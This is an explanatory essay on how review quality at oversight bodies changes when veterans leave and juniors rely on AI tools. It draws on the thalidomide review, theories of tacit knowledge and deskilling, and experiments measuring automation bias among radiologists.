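# How oversight changes when experienced reviewers are replaced by juniors using AI

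## What experienced reviewers know and what changes when they leave

Oversight bodies are public or private organizations that review other people's work, products or systems and can correct or block them. Examples include drug regulators, aviation safety boards, audit teams and the groups that test AI models before release. Their decisions rest on reviewers, who read the files, question applicants and raise objections. Some reviewers are veterans with long practice in the specific task, and others are novices without it. When veterans retire or take other jobs, an oversight body can replace them with novices who use AI to summarize files, run standard analyses and draft findings. The quality of review may then fall, hold steady or improve, depending largely on what the veterans knew, how much of that knowledge the body retains, and how well the novices can tell when the AI is wrong.

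### A drug application in 1960

In September 1960 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave Frances Kelsey, one of its medical officers, an application from the American firm Richardson-Merrell to market thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe since about 1957. The law required proof that a drug was safe, but approval was automatic if the FDA raised no objection within sixty days. Kelsey kept objecting, and the drug never reached the US market. On 30 November 1961 Richardson-Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Thalidomide eventually proved to have caused birth defects in thousands of babies.

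Kelsey describes the review in detail in *Autobiographical Reflections*, a memoir that the FDA hosts. She first objected that the firm's claims were too glowing for the evidence in the file, which held about thirty doctors' reports, many of them closer to testimonials than to studies. The FDA historian John Swann, in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024), adds that she wanted data on long-term toxicity, since people often take sedatives for long periods.

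Early in 1961, Kelsey came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients on thalidomide had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling of the arms and feet. That seemed an odd effect for a simple sleeping pill. She and her colleagues asked what nine months of the drug might do to a fetus if a few months could damage an adult's nerves. Earlier cases had prepared them to ask this. A vitamin K preparation and the antibiotic chloramphenicol had both harmed newborns, whose bodies could not process drugs as an adult's can, and hormones that doctors used against miscarriage had masculinized some female babies. Kelsey had also once studied quinine in embryos.

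She also paid attention to how the applicant behaved. Merrell's contact man, Joseph Murray, had phoned several times after the letter appeared without mentioning nerve damage, and by her recollection she had to raise it herself on about the third call. When he came back from Europe and suggested that poor diet might explain the neuritis, the FDA asked for documentation. A reviewer with doubts could stop the sixty-day clock by declaring an application incomplete, but had to do so in a formal letter before the deadline, with a specific list of deficiencies. Withdrawing a drug after approval was tedious.

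This case is easy to overstate. Kelsey did not foresee missing limbs; she described her objections as theoretical, and the news from Germany surprised her. The FDA also worded one request so loosely that Merrell could name only the doctors who had used the drug on patients for some months. The agency learned of a much wider distribution only after the withdrawal, and it eventually confirmed 17 American cases. Kelsey was also new to the job. She had joined the FDA in August 1960, and she believed thalidomide was her second application. Her supervisors gave it to her because it looked easy. She did have a medical degree, a doctorate in pharmacology, years of research and practice, and colleagues who knew things she did not.

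The FDA has since turned many such lessons into written instructions. Its *Conducting a Clinical Safety Review of a New Product Application* (2005) is a long annotated outline that covers topics from deaths and dropouts to overdose, with separate headings for pregnancy data, the adequacy of patient exposure, and problems known from similar drugs. It was meant partly to keep reviewers from accidentally omitting a critical analysis. An attachment to the agency's review template replaced it in December 2010, according to the FDA's *Drug Safety* page. Under another FDA procedure, the reviewer receives a package of standard safety tables and figures, interprets it, and requests custom analyses where something looks wrong.

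A novice with that outline would ask about pregnancy even without Kelsey's background, which is a real gain. But the novice would not learn from a heading for pregnancy data that tingling fingers in adults could point to a risk to a fetus, or that a firm slow to mention one side effect deserves harder questions about the next. Choosing which further analysis to request still depends on what the reviewer already knows.

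### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Know-how that a person uses but cannot fully put into words or instructions is usually called tacit knowledge. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. His best-known statement of the idea is "we can know more than we can tell," from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966).

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explained why experienced people cannot put all they know into words. A person attends to one thing while relying on many others. A doctor attends to the disease while relying on small signs of it, just as anyone can recognize a familiar face without being able to list its features. Examining the signs one at a time breaks up the whole they formed. He pointed to experiments in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon anticipated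 the shock at the right moments, but when asked which syllables came before it, they named the wrong ones.

Polanyi argued that instruction in a skill works only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to bridge the gap between the teacher's words and the performance. This was his reply to the objection that skills can be put into words, since teachers pass them on. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook and still be of no use until he or she has applied them at the bedside. The same would hold for a novice reviewer with a departing veteran's handover notes.

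Polanyi's term covers several different things, and the sociologist Harry Collins has done most to separate them. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. It stays unspoken because they are keeping a secret, or because it never occurs to them that the other person needs to know. A reviewer's memory of which firms tend to leave things out would fall under this heading.
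- Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do without its owner being able to say how, such as balancing on a bicycle. A pathologist's eye for an abnormal cell is probably a case of it.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, like the rules of a language or the give and take of riding in traffic. Kelsey gives a good example from review. Her colleagues thought it "not sporting" to sit on a weak application in silence and then reject it on the last day.

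*Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to reviewers of the book, says which of these kinds of knowledge people can make explicit. Relational knowledge is easy to make explicit, a bit at a time. Somatic knowledge can in principle be described through scientific study, though reading the description will not teach anyone to ride. Collective knowledge cannot be spelled out "as far as we can foresee", and people acquire it by living and working in the group. Collins gives the example of a master baker, much of whose work machines can take over, but not the judgment of how much variation in the finished loaf is acceptable. A reviewer who decides how poor a clinical study may be before it is too poor is making the same sort of judgment. Collins limited his claim to the foreseeable future, and how far it still holds is an open question because he made it before the arrival of large language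 models, which learn from enormous amounts of social text.

The three kinds of knowledge usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has them, so a veteran cannot tell by introspection which parts could be written down. Cost also limits what gets recorded. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr's point that no set of instructions is ever complete, partly because writing a complete one would be too expensive. So when a veteran leaves, the organization loses a good deal of knowledge that somebody could have recorded.

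### When a reviewer's hunch deserves trust

Tacit knowledge is not always right, and some of what passes for it is prejudice or habit. The most useful account of the difference comes from the psychologists Gary Klein, who had spent his career documenting the successes of expert intuition, and Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his documenting its failures. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they reported that they agreed on most of the important questions.

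Klein and his colleagues found that commanders of firefighting companies usually came up with a single option, rather than narrowing their choices to two and comparing them as the researchers had expected. The commanders recognized the situation as a familiar type, thought of an action that fitted it, and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. If the action had a flaw they adjusted it, and they moved to another option only if the adjustment failed. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making. It can also explain how people notice gaps. *Missing Pieces* (van Gelder, 2016) summarizes Klein's view that experience builds expectations, often unconscious ones, and that when one is violated, a person feels uneasy and wonders what is missing. So someone who has never seen a good set of clinical reports will not feel uneasy when given thirty testimonials instead.

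Careful questioning can uncover the cues behind such recognition, as a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit showed. The nurses could spot infants who were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. When researchers asked them about specific incidents, the nurses described a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training program for newcomers.

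Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting this kind of judgment. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Firefighting and caring for sick infants meet these conditions fairly well, but long-range political forecasting does not, and experienced experts in that field do no better than attentive newspaper readers. A person's confidence doesn't show whether their judgment is skilled, because a lucky guess and a skilled judgment feel the same to the person making them.

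Regulatory review meets the conditions only in part. A reviewer can check a suspected arithmetical error in a table the same afternoon, but may wait years to find out whether a drug harms one patient in ten thousand. A reviewer who blocks the drug will normally never find out. Kelsey found out about thalidomide within about fifteen months, but only because it was already on sale in other countries. So a veteran's judgment can be excellent on one part of a file and poor on another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the rule. They give the example of auditors who are good with hard data such as accounts receivable but may do much less well with signs of fraud.

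So replacing veterans doesn't necessarily make every part of review worse. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 comparisons between clinicians' judgments and mechanical rules, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The rules did better in 63 comparisons, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. A formula has an advantage where cues are weak and noisy because it applies them the same way every time.

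Reviewers with the same years of service can differ in skill. Kahneman and Klein note that colleagues can often tell a highly competent practitioner from a mediocre one with the same length of experience. Experience also does not protect against every kind of error. In *The invisible breast cancer* (2021), a study of radiologists who read images containing abnormalities they were not looking for, neither experience nor performance on the main task predicted who missed them. An organization that wants to know what it is losing therefore has to measure skill directly. One method is to plant known errors in the material and count how many the reviewer finds.

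### Where an organization keeps what it knows

Kelsey was new, but the FDA already had much of what she needed. Organizational memory is what an organization retains from its past in people, routines, records and relationships. *Organizational Memory* (1991), by the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson, lists five places inside an organization where this memory is stored: individuals, culture, transformations (the procedures that turn inputs into outputs), structures (the roles that people fill) and ecology (the physical layout of the workplace). It also lists external archives.

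The FDA's thalidomide review drew on individuals, culture, routines, defined roles and outside sources. Lee Geismar, a chemist who could read German, found mistakes in the firm's translations. The agency's culture included a norm of dealing fairly with applicants and a growing conviction among its pediatricians that a child is not a small adult. A routine prompt on the fifty-ninth day kept applications from slipping through. The chemist, the pharmacologist or the medical officer could hold up a file alone. The layout was a weakness, since the pharmacologists worked in another building, and Frances Kelsey, the medical officer, remarked that "we were not much of a team." The letter that changed the course of the review appeared in a British journal. Warsh (2018) observes that the heroic story of one woman against a powerful company often leaves out her colleagues and the new professional standards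 they shared.

When a veteran resigns, the organization immediately loses the knowledge in that person's head, while its other stores of knowledge thin out more slowly and unevenly. A fifty-ninth-day prompt stays in place no matter who resigns, but the skill of wording a letter so that a company cannot answer half of it survives only if a colleague has learned it. At the FDA, medical officers learned to write such letters largely from the chemists. The metaphor of organizational memory can mislead, because an old file is useful only if somebody knows it exists and thinks to open it.

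### Four changes in one

An oversight body that replaces experienced reviewers with juniors using AI makes at least four changes at once. These changes call for different remedies, but a simple before-and-after comparison of review quality won't separate their effects.

When experienced reviewers leave, the most immediate effect is the loss of their knowledge. This would happen without AI, and it is easiest to isolate where experienced people leave while the tools stay the same. If the loss continues over years of turnover or disuse, it becomes organizational forgetting, the decline of accumulated know-how.

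Unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task without the AI, is also likely to be lower, at least where the veterans were skilled. Two processes can lower it further. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, and it threatens the veterans who stay and start using the tools. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine does the work that would have taught it. To test for deskilling, researchers must measure the same people before and after they start using the tools. People who never acquired the skill have no earlier level to measure, so a test for never-skilling needs a comparison group that learned without the machine.

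Reliance on AI also goes up, which brings a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other available evidence contradicts it. A novice who reviews a drug file with an AI tool must oversee both the drug company and the tool. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognize that something is wrong and have the control to act on it. The usual measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that the human reviewer detects and corrects, but by itself it does not separate automation bias from lack of skill. Suppose a novice working alone finds the planted error in 12 of 20 files. With an AI tool that wrongly reports each file as clean, the same novice finds it in 8 of 20 equally hard files, a catch rate of 40 percent. The eight errors missed when working alone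 reflect a lack of skill, which training might help, and the four additional misses with the tool reflect automation bias. Lisanne Bainbridge saw in the 1980s that the two problems are connected, because automation takes away the practice people need to supervise it.

Finally, learning on the job slows. Ide argues that tacit knowledge is tied to the person who has it, so passing it on takes that person's direct involvement, and novices have traditionally done routine work in exchange for access to experts. He cites research on a Fortune 500 company in which younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. If AI does the routine work, or the veterans have already gone, that exchange breaks down. In Ide's model, learning can suffer even without a fall in the number of junior jobs, if novices end up working alongside less capable experts.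 An oversight body would see little of this in its first year, while cases are still being processed and the AI drafts look competent. It might discover the problem only when it needs new senior reviewers.

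## What theory predicts about losing experts and relying on AI

Most of the theory on this subject comes from writers on industrial plants, law firms and banks. Some argue that when a machine takes over a job, people lose the practice through which they learned it, so later supervisors know less than earlier ones. Others expect AI to give novices the know-how of experts, which would make losing a veteran less harmful than before. The two views lead to different predictions about staff, several of which can be tested.

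### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about operators in industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their job as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, that means monitoring the automatic system and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it fails.

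Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. An experienced operator who has spent years only watching may perform like an inexperienced one. The operator also takes over only when something has gone wrong, when the job requires more skill than usual.

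Knowledge of how the plant behaves has the same problem. People recall best what they use often, and they build this kind of understanding only by acting on the plant and seeing what happens. They mostly forget classroom teaching that they don't practice. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, so they already have this understanding. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. A plant could therefore automate, run well for years, and get into trouble only after the former manual operators had retired. Similarly, a veteran at a drug agency who has written a hundred trial summaries might notice that an AI summary leaves out the patients who dropped out. A successor who has only read such summaries might miss the omission.

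Even a highly motivated person cannot keep close visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check each decision, only judge whether it looks acceptable. Calling a supervisor won't help if the supervisor is out of practice too. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the most spending on operator training.

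Her paper is five pages long and rests more on reasoning than on data. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task with little human involvement. It adds the risk of never-skilling, as distinct from deskilling: people who use agents for work that is new to them may never develop the skills they would need to step in.

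### Why the best experts may end up teaching fewer novices

Bainbridge explains why later supervisors would know less. Ide builds an economic model of who would teach them and what the teacher would gain, which Bainbridge does not consider. In this overlapping-generations model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts, so each generation starts out while the previous one is finishing. An expert needs help with routine tasks, some of which machines can do. Each novice works for one expert and acquires exactly that expert's skill.

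Novices would like to learn from the best experts but have no savings to pay them. They also can't borrow against future earnings, because a lender can neither verify tacit knowledge nor repossess it. Instead, they accept low wages or long hours in exchange for training. Wages cannot fall below zero, so the best experts have more applicants than places. Ide points to the consulting firms McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group, which accept 0.6 and 1 percent of applicants.

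If machines become able to do more of the routine tasks, each expert needs fewer novices. In Ide's illustrative figures, each working expert needs 1.7 novices before the change and 1.2 after it. With 100 experts and 100 novices, the best 59 experts employ all the novices before the change, but afterwards it takes 83. Every novice still has a job, but the 24 additional experts are all weaker than the original 59. The ten best experts together teach 12 novices instead of 17.

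In the short run the change looks like a clear success. With machines twice as productive as novices at these tasks, total output jumps to about 1.68 times what it would otherwise have been. A factor of 1.41 comes from the machines doing the tasks better, and a factor of 1.19 from the additional experts who can now produce. But with every new generation the advantage shrinks by a factor of 0.84, because more people have learned from weaker teachers and go on to teach others:

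| Generations after the change | Output compared with no change |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.19 |
| 3 | just under 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.84 |

Output grows throughout, but by about 10 percent per generation instead of 30. The example's discount rate suggests that each period lasts roughly ten years, so the crossover would come after about thirty years.

The best experts accept this because they gain from the machine today and bear none of the later losses. If novices could borrow, they would offer to pay experts to keep the places that are about to disappear, and some experts would agree. Because novices can't borrow, market prices don't reflect what those places are worth.

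The result can reverse if automation lets experts take on more work. Suppose a veteran reviewer supervises four files at a time with three novices on each, so she teaches twelve. A new tool then reduces the number of novices needed per file to two. If she still handles four files, she teaches only eight. If the tool saves enough of her time for her to handle seven, she teaches fourteen, and good practice spreads faster than before. Ide calls this the scale effect.

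If supervision time adds up across tasks, replacing one novice in three with a machine frees at most a third of the supervisor's time on each file. She could then handle six files instead of four, with the same twelve novices in total, but checking the machine's work uses up some of the time saved. The scale effect therefore outweighs the replacement of novices only if the saving is more than proportional and the machines are much better than the novices they replace. There is no scale effect if her time depends on the slowest novice on the file, because the machine doesn't speed that person up.

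Two of Ide's extensions soften the prediction. Automating tasks that never brought novices into contact with experts does not harm learning, and an expert with fewer novices may teach each of them better. Direct evidence on whether AI has changed who learns from whom is scarce. The closest evidence comes from economists who finished their training in a bad year for academic hiring. They started at lower-ranked institutions, and their research output suffered for years.

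### When training a junior stops being worthwhile

In Ide's basic case every novice still finds a teacher, but a firm may no longer want novices. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that firms train juniors, even though rivals can hire them away once they are useful, because juniors' work covers their cost while they learn. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, but it loses that income if AI does the review.

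*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models this bargain between one expert and one apprentice. AI affects it in two ways. A beginner has to know more than before to add anything to what the AI does alone, and a fully trained person produces more with AI than without it. *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (Kellogg Insight, 2026) describes these effects as a rising floor and a rising ceiling.

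Garicano and Rayo use what they call the expertise leverage ratio to predict whether AI will make apprenticeships less profitable. They first defined it as the value of a trained graduate using AI divided by the output of the AI alone. A later version of *Training in the Age of AI* divides instead by the output of a novice who knows just enough to beat the AI. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, taking on an apprentice is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. For example, under the first definition, if the AI alone produces 100 units of value and a trained person using it produces 300, the ratio is 3, which is above the threshold. If a better AI produces 150 alone and 330 with a trained person, the ratio falls to 2.2, below the threshold, even though both amounts have increased.

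Below the threshold, the expert has less knowledge to sell and the training gets shorter. Further progress in AI could then end apprenticeships altogether, but a ratio below e does not by itself mean they have ended.

### When people stop learning because the advice is good

The novice may also choose to learn less. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of the particular case, such as this patient's symptoms. A good decision needs both, and people usually learn them together. Some of the general knowledge they gain adds to a stock that everyone shares. In their model, AI gives advice only about the particular case, and better advice gives people less reason to study. Each person's contribution to the shared stock is too small for them to lose anything by studying less,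 but the stock shrinks when everyone does it.

The shared stock also needs constant renewal because the world changes. In simplified form, the model's rule is

1/X′ = 1/(X + L) + D

where X is how precisely the community knows the general subject now, X′ is the same a period later, L is what people's learning adds in between, and D is how much the subject has changed. Take X = 5, L = 5 and D = 0.1. The stock then stays at 5. If AI leads people to learn less and L drops to 2, the stock sinks over time to about 3.6 and stays there. But L may not stay at 2. With less general knowledge to draw on, studying a particular case pays off less, so people study even less, and the stock can spiral down to nothing.

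Such a collapse happens only if people cut their effort very sharply once the AI meets their immediate needs. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) notes that summaries of the paper often leave out this condition. A plain-language account of the model, Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), adds that in professions with mandatory training, AI would erode shared knowledge without eliminating it. Most reviewers probably work in such professions.

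In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so it leaves out older people who pass on what they know. A model without veterans can't show what happens when they leave. But it does describe another risk for an oversight body, which is that staff who get good answers from an AI may stop adding to the notes and discussions their colleagues rely on. Acemoglu and his co-authors point to the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, where activity has fallen as people have turned to AI for the same help.

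### The case that expertise will matter less

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) question whether tacit knowledge still passes only from person to person or builds up only through people's own effort, as the models above assume. Earlier machines could only follow written rules, so they couldn't use what people knew tacitly. AI learns from examples, so a system trained on thousands of old review files might pick up some of what the reviewers never wrote down, and novices could then use it. In customer support, the least experienced agents gained the most from an AI assistant, which is an early sign of this effect.

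Whether such a tool makes veterans less necessary depends on which part of the job it does. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, whose work was also changed by computers between 1980 and 2018. Software took over the accounting clerks' simpler tasks and left them with the harder problems. Their wages rose 39 percent and their numbers fell 32 percent, because fewer people could do the remaining work. Software took over the inventory clerks' harder tasks, such as tracking and pricing, and their wages fell 13 percent while their numbers rose 175 percent. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations.

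AI could make experienced reviewers more or less necessary, depending on which part of the review it does. If a tool only compiles safety tables, reviewers still have to interpret them, and the reviewing body would need its experienced reviewers more than before. People with much less experience could do the job if a tool reliably judged whether the evidence is good enough.

Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add that who benefits from AI depends on whether it can work alone. They use a standard model of an organization in which workers handle routine problems and pass the ones they cannot solve to an expert. AI that only advises helps the least knowledgeable people most, because they can solve problems they used to pass up. Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, because it replaces the routine workers below them and frees experts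 for the hard cases. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, calls the extreme case of an advisory AI with expert-level knowledge a "Great Compression", in which everyone works with the AI and produces the same output.

Critics doubt that this will extend to the hardest work. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that AI helps much less with decisions under real uncertainty, such as an unusual patient or a case that no court has seen, and that whether it helps at all with these depends largely on the user's own expertise. AI is improving quickly, so the amount of work in this category is likely to change. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, a reply to Autor in Issues in Science and Technology, raises a concern that would apply even if AI were much better. Senior people need deep expertise even if machines do the routine work, and they used to gain it by struggling with that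 work early in their careers.

### Two staffing paths

People often apply these theories to two quite different situations. In one, veterans leave and juniors continue the work using AI. In the other, veterans stay and use AI themselves, and the organization stops hiring juniors.

The employment evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about the second path. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in a study that Ide cites, found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9 percent relative to other firms, while senior employment did not change. They call this seniority-biased technological change, meaning that the technology replaces entry-level work and makes expert judgment more valuable. Garicano notes that the cut came mainly from slower hiring and that promotions of existing staff went up. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a relative decline of 16 percent in early-career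 employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, also without a matching decline among senior staff. The University of Bath's *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job* cites a fall of roughly 20 percent in US entry-level employment in fields such as software development and customer service between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older workers in those fields grew.

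Ide lists other studies with different results. One found gains for younger workers after AI spread. One from Brazil found that AI displaced young people in administrative jobs but helped them in production jobs, and one from Denmark found little effect on earnings despite wide use of chatbots. So the second path is better documented than the first, but it is not universal.

This evidence covers firms and occupations in general, and it measures what happens when employers adopt AI. It would miss cases where an oversight body ends up on the first path for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a wave of retirements, a budget cut or better pay in the industry it regulates.

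The two paths also lose expertise at very different speeds. If a body has 30 veterans and half of them accept a buyout, it loses 15 people's tacit knowledge in a year, and the juniors have to manage with what they have already learned and what the AI can supply. If the body instead keeps everyone but hires no one, and one veteran retires each year, it takes 15 years to lose the same number. During most of that time its reviews may be as good as before, or better, because the veterans now have AI, but nobody is learning from them. When the body finally has to hire, it too will depend on juniors using AI, with few veterans left to teach them, and those who remain may have lost some skill themselves.

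### Predictions, and where they fit review work badly

The theories lead one to expect different things in staff records and skill tests:

| Theory | What one should observe |
|---|---|
| Bainbridge | Unaided performance declines with time since hands-on practice and is lowest among people who never did the job by hand. The trouble shows up mainly in rare failures. |
| Ide | Results improve at first even if the number of juniors holds steady. More juniors work under weaker experts, and quality suffers once those juniors become the seniors. |
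| Garicano and Rayo | Training gets shorter, and may disappear, where AI alone does nearly as well as a trained person using it. |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Individual decisions improve while people study less and contribute less to shared knowledge. |
| Autor and Thompson | Where AI does the expert part of the job, less expert people enter it and pay falls. Where AI does the simple part, the opposite happens. |
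| Ide and Talamàs | With AI that only advises, novices close much of the gap to veterans. With AI that works alone, the gap widens. |

None of these writers had regulators in mind, and some of their assumptions fit regulatory review poorly. Bainbridge's operators had seconds or minutes to act, while a reviewer often has weeks, and she remarked that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. But her argument about learning through feedback is stronger for review, because her operators could see the plant respond to what they did, while a reviewer may wait years to learn whether a decision was right.

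The apprenticeship models assume that employers train juniors only if it is profitable. A public agency can train people at a loss if its budget allows, so the threshold of e does not determine whether it should. Ide also assumes that everyone can see how skilled an expert is. In review, people often can't, and a novice may seek out a veteran who is confident but not skilled.

In Acemoglu and his co-authors' model, people know how accurate the AI is and give its advice the weight it deserves, so they have no automation bias. The predicted loss of knowledge is therefore in addition to any harm from trusting the AI too much. But the model overstates the loss for review, because in a team of ten a single good memo adds noticeably to what the group knows, and its author may get credit for it.

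More seriously, the optimistic theories don't account for unnoticed errors. In Autor and Thompson's model, nobody needs the expertise for a task once a machine performs it. But an oversight body that has to answer for its decisions still needs someone who can tell when the machine has done the task badly. Ide and Talamàs start from a model in which workers pass a problem up the hierarchy when they fail to solve it, which works only if they notice that they have failed. If a novice and an AI tool both overlook a danger in a file, the novice has no reason to ask a veteran.

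## Experiments that test novices and veterans on AI errors

An organization's ordinary records can't show how often a novice and an AI tool overlook the same danger, because nothing in the file shows the miss. Researchers instead take cases with known answers, arrange for the AI to be wrong on some of them, and count how often people still give the right answer. They can then compare this catch rate between novices and veterans.

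Average accuracy is easier to measure than catch rate, but a reviewer can score well on it while catching few errors. Suppose an AI tool is right on 95 of 100 files. A reviewer who signs whatever the tool produces will also be right on 95. A more careful reviewer catches four of the five errors but wrongly overrules the tool on six other files, and so is right on 93. The first reviewer scores higher but adds nothing, because the tool alone would have given the same result. If one of the five errors concerns a drug like thalidomide, only the second reviewer has a chance of catching it.

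A good experiment counts false alarms as well as caught errors, because a reviewer who objected to everything would catch every error. It should also test people without the AI, to find out which errors they would have made anyway. Few experiments so far do all of this.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the best-known early example, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale that helps doctors decide on the next step in care. A system that the researchers presented as AI suggested a category for each image. Its suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. A press release from RSNA, the study's publisher, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), gives the size of each experience group and an average of more than 15 years' experience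 for the very experienced readers.

The first two columns of figures below come from the experiment. The other two apply those figures to a hypothetical oversight body that runs 1,000 files through an AI tool with a 5 percent error rate, so 50 files carry a wrong suggestion.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy on 1,000 files | Wrong suggestions that end in a wrong decision |
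|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 76.7% | 40 of 50 |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 78.5% | 38 of 50 |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 80.5% | 27 of 50 |

Novices let through almost 50 percent more errors than veterans, even though the two groups' overall accuracy differs by less than four percentage points. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy might accept that difference for a cheaper team. A better tool could make up for the extra errors. Novices using a tool with a 3.4 percent error rate would let through as many errors as veterans using one with a 5 percent error rate, provided that the novices didn't check less carefully as the tool improved.

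The veterans also did poorly, giving a wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the system's suggestion was wrong. Dratsch told RSNA it was surprising that even highly experienced radiologists were affected. The groups differed most clearly when the system suggested a category that was too high. On those images, Dratsch and colleagues reported an average bias score of 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

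The researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with reading without AI, Diagnostic Imaging reported, so the last column of the table should not be read as a forecast. Some of the wrong ratings may reflect difficult images or a lack of skill, and a reader may have rejected the AI's category and then picked another wrong one.

The AI was also simulated, with the researchers deciding where it would go wrong. A real tool's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. The simulated AI was wrong on 30 percent of the 40 test images, six times the rate in the calculation. Errors that frequent give readers reason to be suspicious. If only one file in twenty contains an error, they may stop looking, so the catch rate in daily work could be lower. It could also be higher, because radiologists may take more care with a real patient than in an experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?*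 (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses that still need testing.

A more recent experiment tested the same readers with and without a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report from July 2026, Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and her colleagues had ten readers review a set of mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with the tool. The final analysis covered 60 cases. Where the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. Eye tracking showed they also looked at these images slightly less.

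False alarms had the opposite effect. When the tool wrongly flagged a normal image, the readers' specificity (the share of normal images they correctly cleared) rose from 21 to 39 percent. They could examine a marked spot and dismiss it, which they couldn't do when the tool marked nothing. This matters for a drug agency or an audit team, where the most dangerous AI output is likely to be a summary that reports no problem. The low starting figure also suggests that a real tool tends to raise false alarms on images that people find hard too. The experiment was a pilot, nearly half of its cases had wrong AI output, and the report doesn't compare readers by experience.

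### How much is skill and how much is reliance

Two experiments tested novices and veterans with and without AI. One points mainly to reliance on the tool, and the other mainly to a lack of skill.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nine radiologists in Munich looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. Three were residents with up to a year of neuroradiology, three were board-certified radiologists, and three were board-certified neuroradiologists. Each radiologist read every scan once with a commercial AI tool and once without, at least four weeks apart. The tool had marked at least one harmless vessel as an aneurysm in ten of the scans.

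Without AI, the residents and the neuroradiologists each gave these harmless vessels the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings. When the AI falsely flagged the vessels, the neuroradiologists still did so in 19 readings, but the residents did so in only 7. The residents also recommended a follow-up scan 21 times instead of 9. Since the two groups performed equally without AI, the difference on these vessels came from the residents' reliance on the tool rather than from a lack of skill.

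Unlike most others, the same experiment lets us compare veterans without AI to novices with it, which is often the change an oversight body makes when it replaces its veterans. The neuroradiologists working alone found 94 percent of the aneurysms and had a specificity of 88 percent. The residents with AI found all of the aneurysms, up from 69 percent without it, but had a specificity of only 66 percent. On these scans, replacing the neuroradiologists with residents using AI would have caught slightly more disease but raised more false alarms.

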